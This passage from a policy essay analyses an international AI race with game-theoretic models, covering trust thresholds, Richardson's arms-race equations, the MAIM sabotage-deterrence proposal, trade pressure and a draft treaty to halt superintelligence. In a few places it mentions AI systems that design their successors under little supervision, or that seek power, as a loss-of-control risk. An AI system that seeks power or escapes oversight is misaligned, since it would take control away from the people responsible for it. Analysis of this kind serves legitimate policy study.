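But some defences also help a state that cheats. A shield against retaliation, or a large reserve of chips, might raise the value of racing alone from 3 to 3.8. The threshold would then rise to about 0.71, slightly higher than with no defences. If racing alone were worth more than 4, the state would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be the better choice however much it trusted its rival.

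A rival's defences matter too, because they reduce what the state could gain by cheating.

| Situation | Value of restraint alone | Value of racing alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 0 | 3 | 67% |
| The state can recover from a rival's cheating | 1.5 | 3 | 33% |
| Its defences also make its own cheating pay better | 1.5 | 3.8 | 71% |
| Both sides can recover, so cheating gains less | 1.5 | 2 | 20% |

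In this example, then, a government has some reason to welcome a rival's spare transformers and offline bank records.

Both sides have to reach their thresholds of trust. A state that is 80% sure of its rival will still race if it believes the rival distrusts it and is about to race as a result. Inspection helps by raising trust, and the right defences lower the amount each side needs.

Katzke and Futerman concluded that verification could be far from perfect, because the trust a state needs is always below certainty and falls as mutual racing looks worse. If the state valued mutual racing at 1 instead of 2, it would need only 50% trust without any defences. They thought inspections might matter mostly at the start, after which trust would grow by itself as each side saw the other keep the treaty. This seems optimistic for AI, because a rival that hid its violations well would build up the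 same trust.

Faster detection reduces the reward for cheating. In the model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the first state to break an agreement has roughly even odds of winning the race that follows if its rival finds out quickly, and much better odds if it doesn't. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing, and a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe for everyone. At even odds, cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than keeping the agreement is worth. At 90% odds, cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44, so the state does better by breaking the agreement.

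A reserve of chips and researchers can steady an agreement by helping its owner catch up if a rival cheats. The same reserve would improve the owner's odds if the owner cheated first. A reserve that takes months to mobilise is therefore less threatening than one that is ready overnight, but also less useful as a defence.

### When reactions settle and when they run away

The trust dilemma treats restraint as a single choice, whereas states usually build up a little at a time and watch each other as they go. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who studied the causes of war, described this process with two equations, which appear with their derivations in the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*:

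dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The two states' levels of armament are x and y, and the left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which that level changes. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The numbers a and b measure the cost and fatigue of keeping up defences, which slow the build-up. The terms g and h represent each state's grievances, which add to the build-up, or its contentment, which subtracts from it. The levels settle if ab is greater than kl. They don't settle if kl is greater, because the states' reactions to each other are then stronger than the pressure to economise.

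If a = b = g = h = 1 and k = l = 0.5, each side's arms settle at a level of 2. At that level, the rival's arms and the grievance each add 1 to the pressure to build, and cost subtracts 2. If k = l = 1.2, with the other values unchanged, the build-up never stops. The table shows each side's level if both start from zero.

| Time | k = l = 0.5 | k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 years | 2.0 | 32 |
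| 20 years | 2.0 | 268 |

A race can still settle at a high level. With k = l = 0.9, each side stops at 10, five times the level in the calmer case.

Mistaking defences for weapons raises the reaction rates k and l. Suppose each side would react at a rate of 1.2 to weapons, but half of what its rival builds is purely defensive. If both sides recognise the defensive half and ignore it, they react to the total at a rate of 0.6, and each side's arms level settles at 2.5. If neither can tell the halves apart, both react to the total at 1.2, and their arms levels grow without limit.

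If only one side misreads the other, kl is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 and the race still settles. The side that misreads settles at about 7.9 and the other at about 5.7, so one government's mistake makes both build much more. A calm government can therefore prevent a runaway race with a nervous one, as long as it is willing to stay behind.

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants a fight. If both are defensive (k = l = 1.2) but contented (g = h = −1), the balance point is 5. Two states that start below 5 will gradually disarm, while two that start above it will race. An accident or a false alarm could push a peaceful pair above 5. Richardson suspected that people often mistook defensiveness (k or l) for aggressive intentions (g or h).

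He tested the equations on the years before the First World War, when the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increase in spending against its level, the points lay almost on a straight line, which he called a "marvelously good fit". But he had only four points, and any spending that grew at a steady percentage would also give a straight line, whatever caused the growth.

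Richardson also tried a version of his model in which each state reacts to the gap between its own arms and its rival's, instead of to the rival's total. In that version, arms levels always settle. He rejected it as a full explanation because arms races do happen, but it suggests that states content with parity are safer than states alarmed by any rival strength.

*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) adds the decisions that Richardson's equations leave out. In its model, states choose in each period whether to build weapons and whether to attack. Two equal states may stop building once they have enough weapons that one more round of building by either, a "break out", would not give it enough advantage to be worthwhile. Some preparation may therefore be part of a stable agreement. If AI research speeds up and a single round of break out becomes more valuable, both sides would probably build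 more before they felt safe enough to stop.

In *The Adversarial Discount*, the model of AI in cybersecurity, the race also settles from any starting point under certain conditions. It can settle quickly with the defender ahead, or it can settle with both sides investing heavily and the attacker keeping the advantage. Stability alone is a fairly low standard, since two countries could spend enormous sums for decades and be no safer.

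### Models of races to build AI

Models of AI races include a risk that Richardson's arms race equations leave out, which is that a technology could destroy its owner. They usually represent this risk as a choice between speed and safety.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the race that many later models start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so careful teams are slower. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

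For capabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to gamble. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. (With low enmity and a technology that rewards risk more than skill, sharing everything can be safer than letting each team know only about itself.)

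Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race without an agreement, so their finding does not necessarily count against inspections, which exist to provide information. They noted that secrecy can make an agreement harder to reach. The finding is still a reason to prefer inspections that reveal whether a rival complies without revealing how close it is to the frontier. The model also suggests how defences could help, because enmity falls if good preparation makes a rival's victory survivable. In the two-team race with full information, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

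*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. A state that waits long enough learns to use the technology safely, but its rival may win first. Both states consider a disaster worse than losing.

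Safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, they can settle into a more cautious pattern. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would then always use the powerful version. Larger safety improvements help, and so do small ones when enmity is already high enough that both states would use the powerful version anyway.

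The other main result is that the state that is behind waits if enmity is moderate or if it is too weak to have much chance. *Safety Not Guaranteed* treats a wide gap as safer than a close race in these cases. But a bitter and fairly capable lagging state will gamble, and the danger then falls if it catches up.

After a breakout, the victim is behind the violator. A restart reserve that let the victim draw level might calm the race that followed, but a reserve that left it behind but close enough to gamble on catching up could make the race worse than having no reserve.

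*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) analyses when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is only a coordination problem. In its model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The winner's payoff is A and the loser's is B, and both payoffs fall by c if either country accelerates. A country that keeps the normal pace while the other accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half.

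Accelerating against a country that keeps the normal pace adds a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected payoff and subtracts c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual restraint is stable once both countries expect it. If A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.3 and c is 1, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so both countries race. If good defences raised B, the loser's payoff, from 2 to 6, the gain would fall to 0.8 and restraint could hold, even though AI had become no more dangerous and neither country trusted the other more.

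In a longer version, the countries also receive a payoff every round until AGI arrives. With the original numbers and a 10% chance of AGI arriving in any round, restraint holds if the normal pace yields at least 0.07 more per round than accelerating. At a 50% chance, it must yield at least 0.6 more. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to negotiate early. Abraham and colleagues added that threatening to answer acceleration with acceleration works only if each country can detect what the other is doing.

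In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled a choice between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. They assumed that a system built in a race has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They also let the cost of losing control exceed the value of winning. For two evenly matched states, their formulas give the thresholds below. A cost of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

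| | Cost above which a mutual pause can hold | Cost above which each state pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the winner's payoff | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but success is more uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the thresholds in the two columns, the states are in a trust dilemma. Below the first threshold, both race. Both thresholds fall if defences let the loser keep something, and rise as it becomes more certain that superintelligence is possible. The progress of 2026 may therefore have made a pause harder to sustain, unless it also made leaders more afraid.

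If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time when both race or both pause, and the harm from losing control is 2. The leader pauses, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe. The laggard races, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 33%. It would pause only if the harm were above about 3.7. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion", and it is roughly what Dodge and Hochberg expect from China.

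Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. This evidence shows more worry among researchers and voters than among the people who would order a race. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he considers the harm small. Root (2026), another RAND researcher, found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, could also create conditions for cooperation.

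None of these models treats defence as a separate choice, and no AI race has finished that could test them. But in several of them, narrowing the gap between winning and losing makes restraint easier. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend something similar for the United States. Under their plan, the country would spend on making its AI systems more resilient and on countering an adversary's military AI, without trying to win the race or slow it. Resilience mostly reduces the harm of losing. The ability to counter a rival's forces could also make it safer for the United States to cheat on an agreement, so the plan's effect on China would depend on how the money was divided between the two.

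### Whether fear or weakness drives racing

Most of these models also assume that each side knows what the other wants. Political scientists have two rival accounts of what happens when a side doesn't know this, which Jervis contrasted in the 1970s.

In the spiral account, frightened states drive one another to arm. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds itself, with each side's hostile behaviour provoking more from the other. The security dilemma is one cause. The First World War is the usual example, and *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) cites the British foreign secretary Edward Grey, who put much of the blame on how each side interpreted the other's arms purchases. The remedy in this account is to reassure the rival and avoid preparations that look like an attack.

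In the deterrence account, an ambitious state races because it thinks it can win. It takes concessions and weak defences as signs that nobody will resist, so the remedy is for its rivals to prepare visibly and early.

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that a build-up can make even a rational, unbiased rival more afraid, because aggressive states are more likely to build. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is aggressive, and that an aggressive state would build up 90% of the time. If peaceful states build up only 10% of the time, seeing a build-up should raise the government's estimate from 30% to about 79%. If peaceful states build up half the time, the estimate should rise only to about 44%. Defences that every sensible country is known to prepare are therefore less alarming than unusual ones.

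The doubt is worse with AI because a rival's intentions matter most once it has a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is approaching such an advantage and knows whether it would use it to violate a weaker state's sovereignty. The weaker state doesn't know, and by the time it finds out, it can do little in response.

Richardson's equations suggest that a rival's response to a change in arms would help show what drives it. Two rivals could each have settled at an arms level of 2 while facing a country whose level is also 2. One is frightened, with a strong reaction (k = 0.9) and little grievance (g = 0.2). The other is ambitious, with a weak reaction (k = 0.1) and a strong drive of its own (g = 1.8). Their current arms levels don't show which is which, but if the country cuts its level to 1, the frightened rival falls to 1.1 while the ambitious one stays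 at 1.9. A rival that fully fit the deterrence account would build more, because it would see an opening.

The best evidence of whether a rival is arming from ambition or fear is what it does after the other side holds back and can prove it. The Soviet germ weapons programme grew after the American one ended, which suggests ambition more than fear, although American disinformation makes the case less clear.

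It would help to know whether a rival started an AI project before or after it learned of the defence it blames for the project. A frightened government should also welcome inspections that would ease its fear, though it might refuse them to protect its secrets. Records of internal debates would be the most informative, but they usually come out decades too late.

Even a real slowdown might be hard to interpret. If American companies slowed and Chinese progress slowed too, China might have been reassured, or it might have been short of chips. If Chinese progress continued, the cause might be ambition, or companies that wanted customers and ignored both governments.

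### Whether AI competition is an arms race

That last possibility is the basis for an objection to the whole comparison. Most AI developers are private companies that want revenue, and they would compete even if the United States and China were close allies. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 forecast that private investment in AI would reach $200 billion a year, and they describe several overlapping races among states, companies and researchers with different incentives. They also cite evidence that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models and China more about spreading AI through its economy, in which case the two countries are not in the same race.

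Katzke and Futerman similarly argued that keeping a general lead in technology, which they considered the main American policy in 2024, doesn't require a race to superintelligence. A country can also gain a great deal of power by using AI widely, whoever invents it first.

The objection is right about most of the motives. In Richardson's terms, commercial ambition belongs in g and h, because it speeds up development whatever the rival state does. Reassuring Beijing would do little to slow a company trying to beat another company in the same city. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a commercial version of the race to cut corners, in which companies profit from using AI systems that nobody has properly checked while society bears much of the risk. An agreement between states would need domestic rules to deal with these commercial incentives.

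A rival reacts to what a model can do, whatever the motive for building it. Governments have also entered the competition through export controls, subsidies and limits on investment. Competition that starts for commercial reasons can therefore still produce the reactions of an arms race.

In his calculations, Richardson subtracted each side's exports to the other from its defence budget, treating trade as goodwill that offsets a threat. On that view, restricting chip sales to China raises tension both by removing some of that goodwill and by signalling that Washington regards the technology as a weapon. The restrictions may still be worthwhile if they slow a dangerous project.

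How people talk about the competition could also change it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the common argument that "if we don't build it, then they will", where "they" can be China or just another American company. Such talk can decide the outcome of a trust dilemma, though it would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would race anyway. In the first example, a government that was 70% sure its rival would hold back would do the same, but it would start racing if constant talk of an inevitable race lowered its confidence to 60%.

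## Threats to disable or punish a violator's AI programme

Backups and repaired software help a country survive an attack by a rival's AI, but a government might prefer to stop the rival from building that AI. It could threaten to disable the project, or to restrict trade until the work stops.

The case for such threats rests on doubts that defences can be good enough. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants superintelligence banned, set out these doubts in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, are cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against. In cybersecurity, defenders might win in the end, but there will probably be a period when AI can break into vital systems before they are fully repaired. A superintelligence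 might also invent new weapons. The researchers considered it overwhelmingly likely that at least one such technology would be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

This is a much better argument for stopping a superintelligence than for stopping a slightly improved hacking model, which a well-prepared country could withstand.

A government that threatened sabotage would probably still call its policy defensive. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja argued that a state with sole control of a superintelligence might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. American promises to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. On this view, the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and a rival that threatens its project is acting in self-defence. Iskander Rehman and other researchers at RAND had called the threat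 of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

International law gives Hendrycks and Khoja only limited support. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. The builder could also claim to be acting defensively, since it might want superintelligence only because it feared its rival would build it first.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

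The best-known plan of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which a superpower that launched a nuclear attack on the other would have been destroyed in return.

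Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that MAIM may soon exist whether or not anyone chooses it, because major powers already have the means and motive to threaten one another's AI projects. They denied advocating attacks, and suggested ways to make the situation more stable.

The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of AI research without people. Critics pointed out that the United States and China were only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. AI systems would also be designing their successors with very little supervision, which would increase the risk of losing control and give even the builder's allies reason to object.

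A state that saw a recursion coming would start by saying what it objected to and what it might do. If the project continued, the state would interfere on a small scale and threaten to go further. Barnett and Scher describe an escalation ladder that could eventually reach the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The early steps show the rival that the threat is serious and leave it time to stop.

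MAD deters through retaliation, whereas MAIM is supposed to deter by making the project unlikely to succeed. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a state and the project costs 20. If a rival has a 90% chance of stopping the project, building has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10, so the state does better not to start. The threat fails if that chance is below 80%. The threat can work even if the state never learns who stopped the project, because the project is lost either way.

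Rehman and colleagues objected that the threat to disable a project adds little, because a state that holds back gives up its project anyway. Iklé similarly complained that restorative measures deter poorly because they leave a caught violator no worse off. In the example, the only extra penalty for trying is the 20 spent on the project. Suppose leaders thought their rival would win unless their own project succeeded, and valued a rival's win at −150. Starting would then be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−150) − 20 = −145, slightly better than the −150 from holding back, so they would start even with a 90% chance of failure.

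Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might choose safer methods if its rivals objected most strongly to a recursion. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least learn how determined it was. These benefits are real, but slowing a rival and learning about it fall short of deterring it.

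### Whether a rival could see the project in time

A threat to stop a recursion is useful only if the state making it can tell when one is happening. Writing in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold questioned whether states can do this (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, 2025). States can watch chips, data centres and computing power, but progress may come from better algorithms or more efficient use of data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its efficiency surprised senior officials in the Biden and Trump administrations.

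Arnold described two ways American analysts could misjudge China's AI progress. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might learn of a powerful new model design too late. Research spread across many laboratories would make both mistakes more likely, and so would disinformation, since a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to understate its progress.

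False alarms are a particular problem when the event is rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has started a recursion, and that an intelligence service would detect a recursion 90% of the time but would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about 32% of alarms would be correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a rival that had not started a recursion.

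Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that poor intelligence could lead to mistaken attacks, but argued that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, which would tempt frightened states to strike early even without MAIM. They added that MAIM at least recommends more openness and some steps short of force. This is a fair defence of the openness and the intermediate steps, but a weaker defence of the threat itself, because a government that has publicly promised to act may find it harder to ignore an ambiguous warning.

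Arnold expected the spying to speed up the race and raise tensions, because an agent who can measure a laboratory's progress can probably steal its methods as well. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, but states racing for superintelligence might not.

### Where the line would be

Even a state with perfect intelligence about a rival's AI programme would need to decide when to act. Leading companies already use AI for much of their research, and a laboratory could pass gradually from mostly automated to fully automated work without a single event that an outsider would recognise. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's agreement, raised a different problem, that recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving too little time for a rival that waited for it to start before acting.

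Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most forecasts put the interval at months to years. If those forecasts proved wrong, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier limit. They also argued that deterrence can work without a precise line. No state has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, even though nobody has specified how much damage would bring a military response. They agreed that a very vague limit, such as a ban on "AGI", would not work, and wanted continuing talks to clarify what each side would not accept.

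The comparison with attacks on power grids is only partly convincing. A government knows whether it has ordered an attack on a grid, but it may not know when its companies moved from AI-assisted research to recursive self-improvement. Attacking a grid also brings no reward comparable to superintelligence, so fewer states are tempted to test the limit.

The rival's leaders must understand the threat, too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". That could be a laboratory director who starts an automated training run without realising that a foreign government considers it grounds for an attack.

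### Hidden and protected projects

Hendrycks and Khoja considered AI projects easy to threaten because frontier data centres are enormous, produce a lot of heat and are hard to put underground, and because most laboratories have poor security. Smaller sites would be harder to find, as the 10,000 chips missing from the earlier audit showed. Arnold objected that MAIM relies on future AI-assisted inspections to cope once development needs fewer chips. Those tools might not be ready in time.

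A state could also protect a project that it can't hide. Suppose another 20 units of spending would cut the rival's chance of stopping the project from 90% to 50%. Building would then be worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10, and the threat would no longer deter the state. If the same protection cost 40, building would be worth −10 and the state would still be deterred. MAIM therefore depends on protection being expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja thought it would remain expensive in the near future, because a laboratory that spent heavily on security would fall behind its competitors.

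They also wanted states to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals saw it as a serious escalation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences for a similar reason. Barnett and Scher wrote that a system based on threats of sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had enough ability to disrupt it. If one side fell short in either respect, both sides might be safer if that side improved.

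Few defence ministries would want to help a rival get better at attacking their country's laboratories. Doing so would also conflict with defences against theft. The isolated computers and vetted staff that protect a model from thieves would also make it harder to sabotage, so a laboratory that followed IFP's security advice might appear to be preparing for breakout. Leaving the laboratory unprotected would reassure the rival but expose its models to theft.

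### Escalation, and the temptation to rush

Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But unlike Iran, the United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, and an attack by either on the other's data centres could start a war that neither wants.

Arnold worried about a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it believes superintelligence is close, and so decides to attack first. Anonymous sabotage could add to the confusion. MAIM does not require the victim to know who was responsible, but the victim would probably guess and might retaliate against the wrong country.

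Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the alternative could be worse. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose all-out war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work. A limited response would give it another choice. *Against racing to AGI* similarly concludes that the risk of escalation rises under both a deterrence regime and an uncontrolled race. It adds that if deterrence slowed development, researchers would have more time to solve the technical problems of controlling AI. But the systems that each state used to police its rivals might be more likely to seek power. States would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so the size of this extra risk is unclear.

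The danger may be greatest near the end of the AI race. *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that AI competition will not settle into a nuclear-style stalemate because the first state to succeed could win everything. The two powers would enter a "suicide region", in which both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success more. Each would be tempted to launch an unfinished system before its rival did.

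The threat of sabotage could strengthen the temptation to skip safety work. Suppose a project needs six more months of safety work, and its leaders expect a 30% chance of successful sabotage in each month. They would have a 12% chance of finishing the work, compared with 74% if the monthly risk were 5%. A threat strong enough to deter a state from starting a project could therefore lead a state with a project already under way to skip its safety work.

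MAIM's proposed solution is to act early, when the rival's AI begins to improve itself recursively, and to leave the rival a way to back down. This would help if the trigger for action were clear and the rival knew of it in advance. The Lowy argument also assumes that leaders consider defeat worse than a probable catastrophe. Leaders who expected a rushed superintelligence to destroy their own country would have less reason to launch it, as Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium showed.

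Even if MAIM worked, it might not last. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that it would be temporary because hardware and algorithms would keep improving while states deterred one another. Hendrycks and Khoja also wanted it mainly to give states some years to move to a more stable system based on verification.

### Punishment through trade

Trade restrictions carry less risk of war. They can also harm the violator beyond the loss of the project, which sabotage mostly doesn't. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argued that China would not accept an agreement that left it permanently in second place. They recommended that the United States be ready to threaten this kind of pressure, or "throttling", so that both countries would agree to slow frontier AI development.

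Suppose Chinese leaders value continued racing at 10 and a deal that keeps China in second place at 7. Restrictions would have to lower the value of racing by more than 3 to make the deal the better choice. If the deal left China some room to catch up and was worth 9, a reduction of just over 1 would be enough. Better terms can replace some of the pressure, and they make China less likely to look for a way out of the deal later.

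The same threat could help to keep a deal in force. If China would gain 4 units from cheating and inspectors would catch it 80% of the time, the resulting restrictions would have to cause it a loss of more than 5 units to deter it, since 0.8 × 5 = 4. China would also have to believe that the restrictions would end once it complied, because it would have nothing to gain by obeying if the United States planned to keep them regardless.

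Advanced chips are an obvious target for restrictions because a country needs them to compete in an AI race. Restricting them can both punish a violator and slow its project, but only gradually. Chips that China already owned would keep running, so a cutoff imposed after a violation might have little effect on a training run that needed only a few more months. It would also push China to make more of its own chips, which would weaken the next threat of a cutoff.

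The United States has already used up some of this leverage. It tightened its restrictions on advanced chips days before the November summit, so it can no longer threaten to withhold the chips they cover. It could still offer to relax the restrictions in return for a deal.

Washington may not follow a consistent policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and strictly enforcing them, but considers a middle path more likely. Goldstein and Salib's proposal needs both enforcement strict enough to hurt and a president willing to ease it as part of a bargain, and a middle path might not provide both.

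The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, is more doubtful about the bargain. It argues that Beijing is largely unwilling to make or keep strong commitments on AI safety, and it favours pressure. If that is right, the pressure would have to remain available throughout the agreement. But Iklé doubted that governments could sustain economic sanctions, which also harm the country imposing them.

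China would want leverage of its own in case the United States cheated, since an agreement under which only the United States could punish violations would do little to reassure Beijing. China has some leverage through its supply of rare earths, a group of metals that many high-technology industries need. It restricted exports of them in 2025.

### What the draft treaty allows

MIRI's draft combines peaceful pressure with a right to use force. A state that suspected a violation would first ask for an explanation. The other state would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the agreement's executive council could order an inspection, and the suspected state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The process could take about a week if the council voted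 immediately.

Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the council could respond to a violation it found by requiring more monitoring, making the violator surrender AI hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending "protective actions". Protective actions are measures to stop dangerous AI development, and they could include military force. Except in an emergency, states would first have to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

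A state could act without the council's permission, but only with credible evidence that someone was developing or about to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an oversized training run could count as such a breach even if its owner only wanted a better translation program. Any response would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

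The state would have to announce what it was targeting, why, and what would make it stop. It could not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government, and it would have to limit harm to civilians where practical. Other parties would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards and could penalise a state that had acted without good reason.

The members would deny non-members AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and could use force against a non-member that appeared to be building superintelligence. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip factories, and it could still be targeted afterwards. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required only six months' notice and an explanation for withdrawal.

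The two published versions differ in who can order an inspection. In the version that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. It can order an inspection by majority vote, and no member has a veto. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the council starts with only the United States and China and needs consensus to order an inspection, so either could block an inspection of itself. This makes the second version easier for the two powers to accept, but if one cheats, the other has little to rely on except its own intelligence and threats.

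### Threats with and without an agreement

| | Under the draft treaty | By one state alone |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Written limits on training, chips and research | Whatever the state considers an imminent threat |
| Evidence | Declarations, inspections and shared intelligence | Mostly the state's own spying |
| Before using force | Questions, inspection and sanctions, except in an emergency | Whatever warnings the state chooses to give |
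| Retaliation | Members promise not to retaliate | No promise |
| Review afterwards | The council can penalise misuse | None |

Better evidence may be the most valuable difference an agreement makes. In the earlier example, an alarm was correct about 32% of the time. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms from 10% to 1%, an alarm would be correct about 83% of the time. Written limits would also help governments avoid accidental violations.

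The treaty's promises would be hardest to keep when members needed them most. Under the draft, the United States would agree not to retaliate if China destroyed an American data centre after finding credible evidence of a violation. No president could easily keep that promise, and China could not safely rely on it. A state outside the treaty would not have made that promise at all. The emergency exception could also let a state act on its own judgement of evidence that nobody else had checked, much as it would without a treaty.

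The promise might be more believable for smaller measures. A government could quietly accept a foreign power disabling a few machines in an illegal cluster, especially if it had not known about the cluster, but it would find a missile strike much harder to accept.

### Whether readiness to strike helps an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja thought threats could lead states to cooperate. Wary states would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations. Threats could also give reluctant states a reason to accept inspections, which would protect them from attacks based on bad intelligence.

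The earlier trust dilemma shows how this could work. With the values used there (4 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone), a state needed 67% trust to hold back. Suppose each side can now stop the other's secret project half the time. If a state stops its rival's project, the outcome is worth 3 to it, a little less than peaceful restraint. If its own project is stopped, the outcome is worth 0. Restraint alone and racing alone are then both worth 1.5 on average, so the state needs much less trust to hold back.

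But mistaken strikes would make mutual restraint less valuable, because a state could suffer an attack while keeping every promise.

| Situation | Value of mutual restraint | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side can stop a secret project | 4 | 67% |
| Each can stop half of them, with no mistakes | 4 | 17% |
| The same, with some mistaken strikes | 2 | 50% |
| The same, with more mistaken strikes | 1.5 | No amount is enough |

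In the last case, a state would race even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back, because keeping the agreement would no longer protect it. The benefit of being able to strike therefore depends heavily on inspections good enough to prevent mistakes.

The example also overlooks that a force able to disable an illegal cluster could disable a legal one, or the computers that run a country's hospitals. A rival would have trouble knowing which targets the force was meant for, so preparing it could cause the same alarm as other ambiguous defences.

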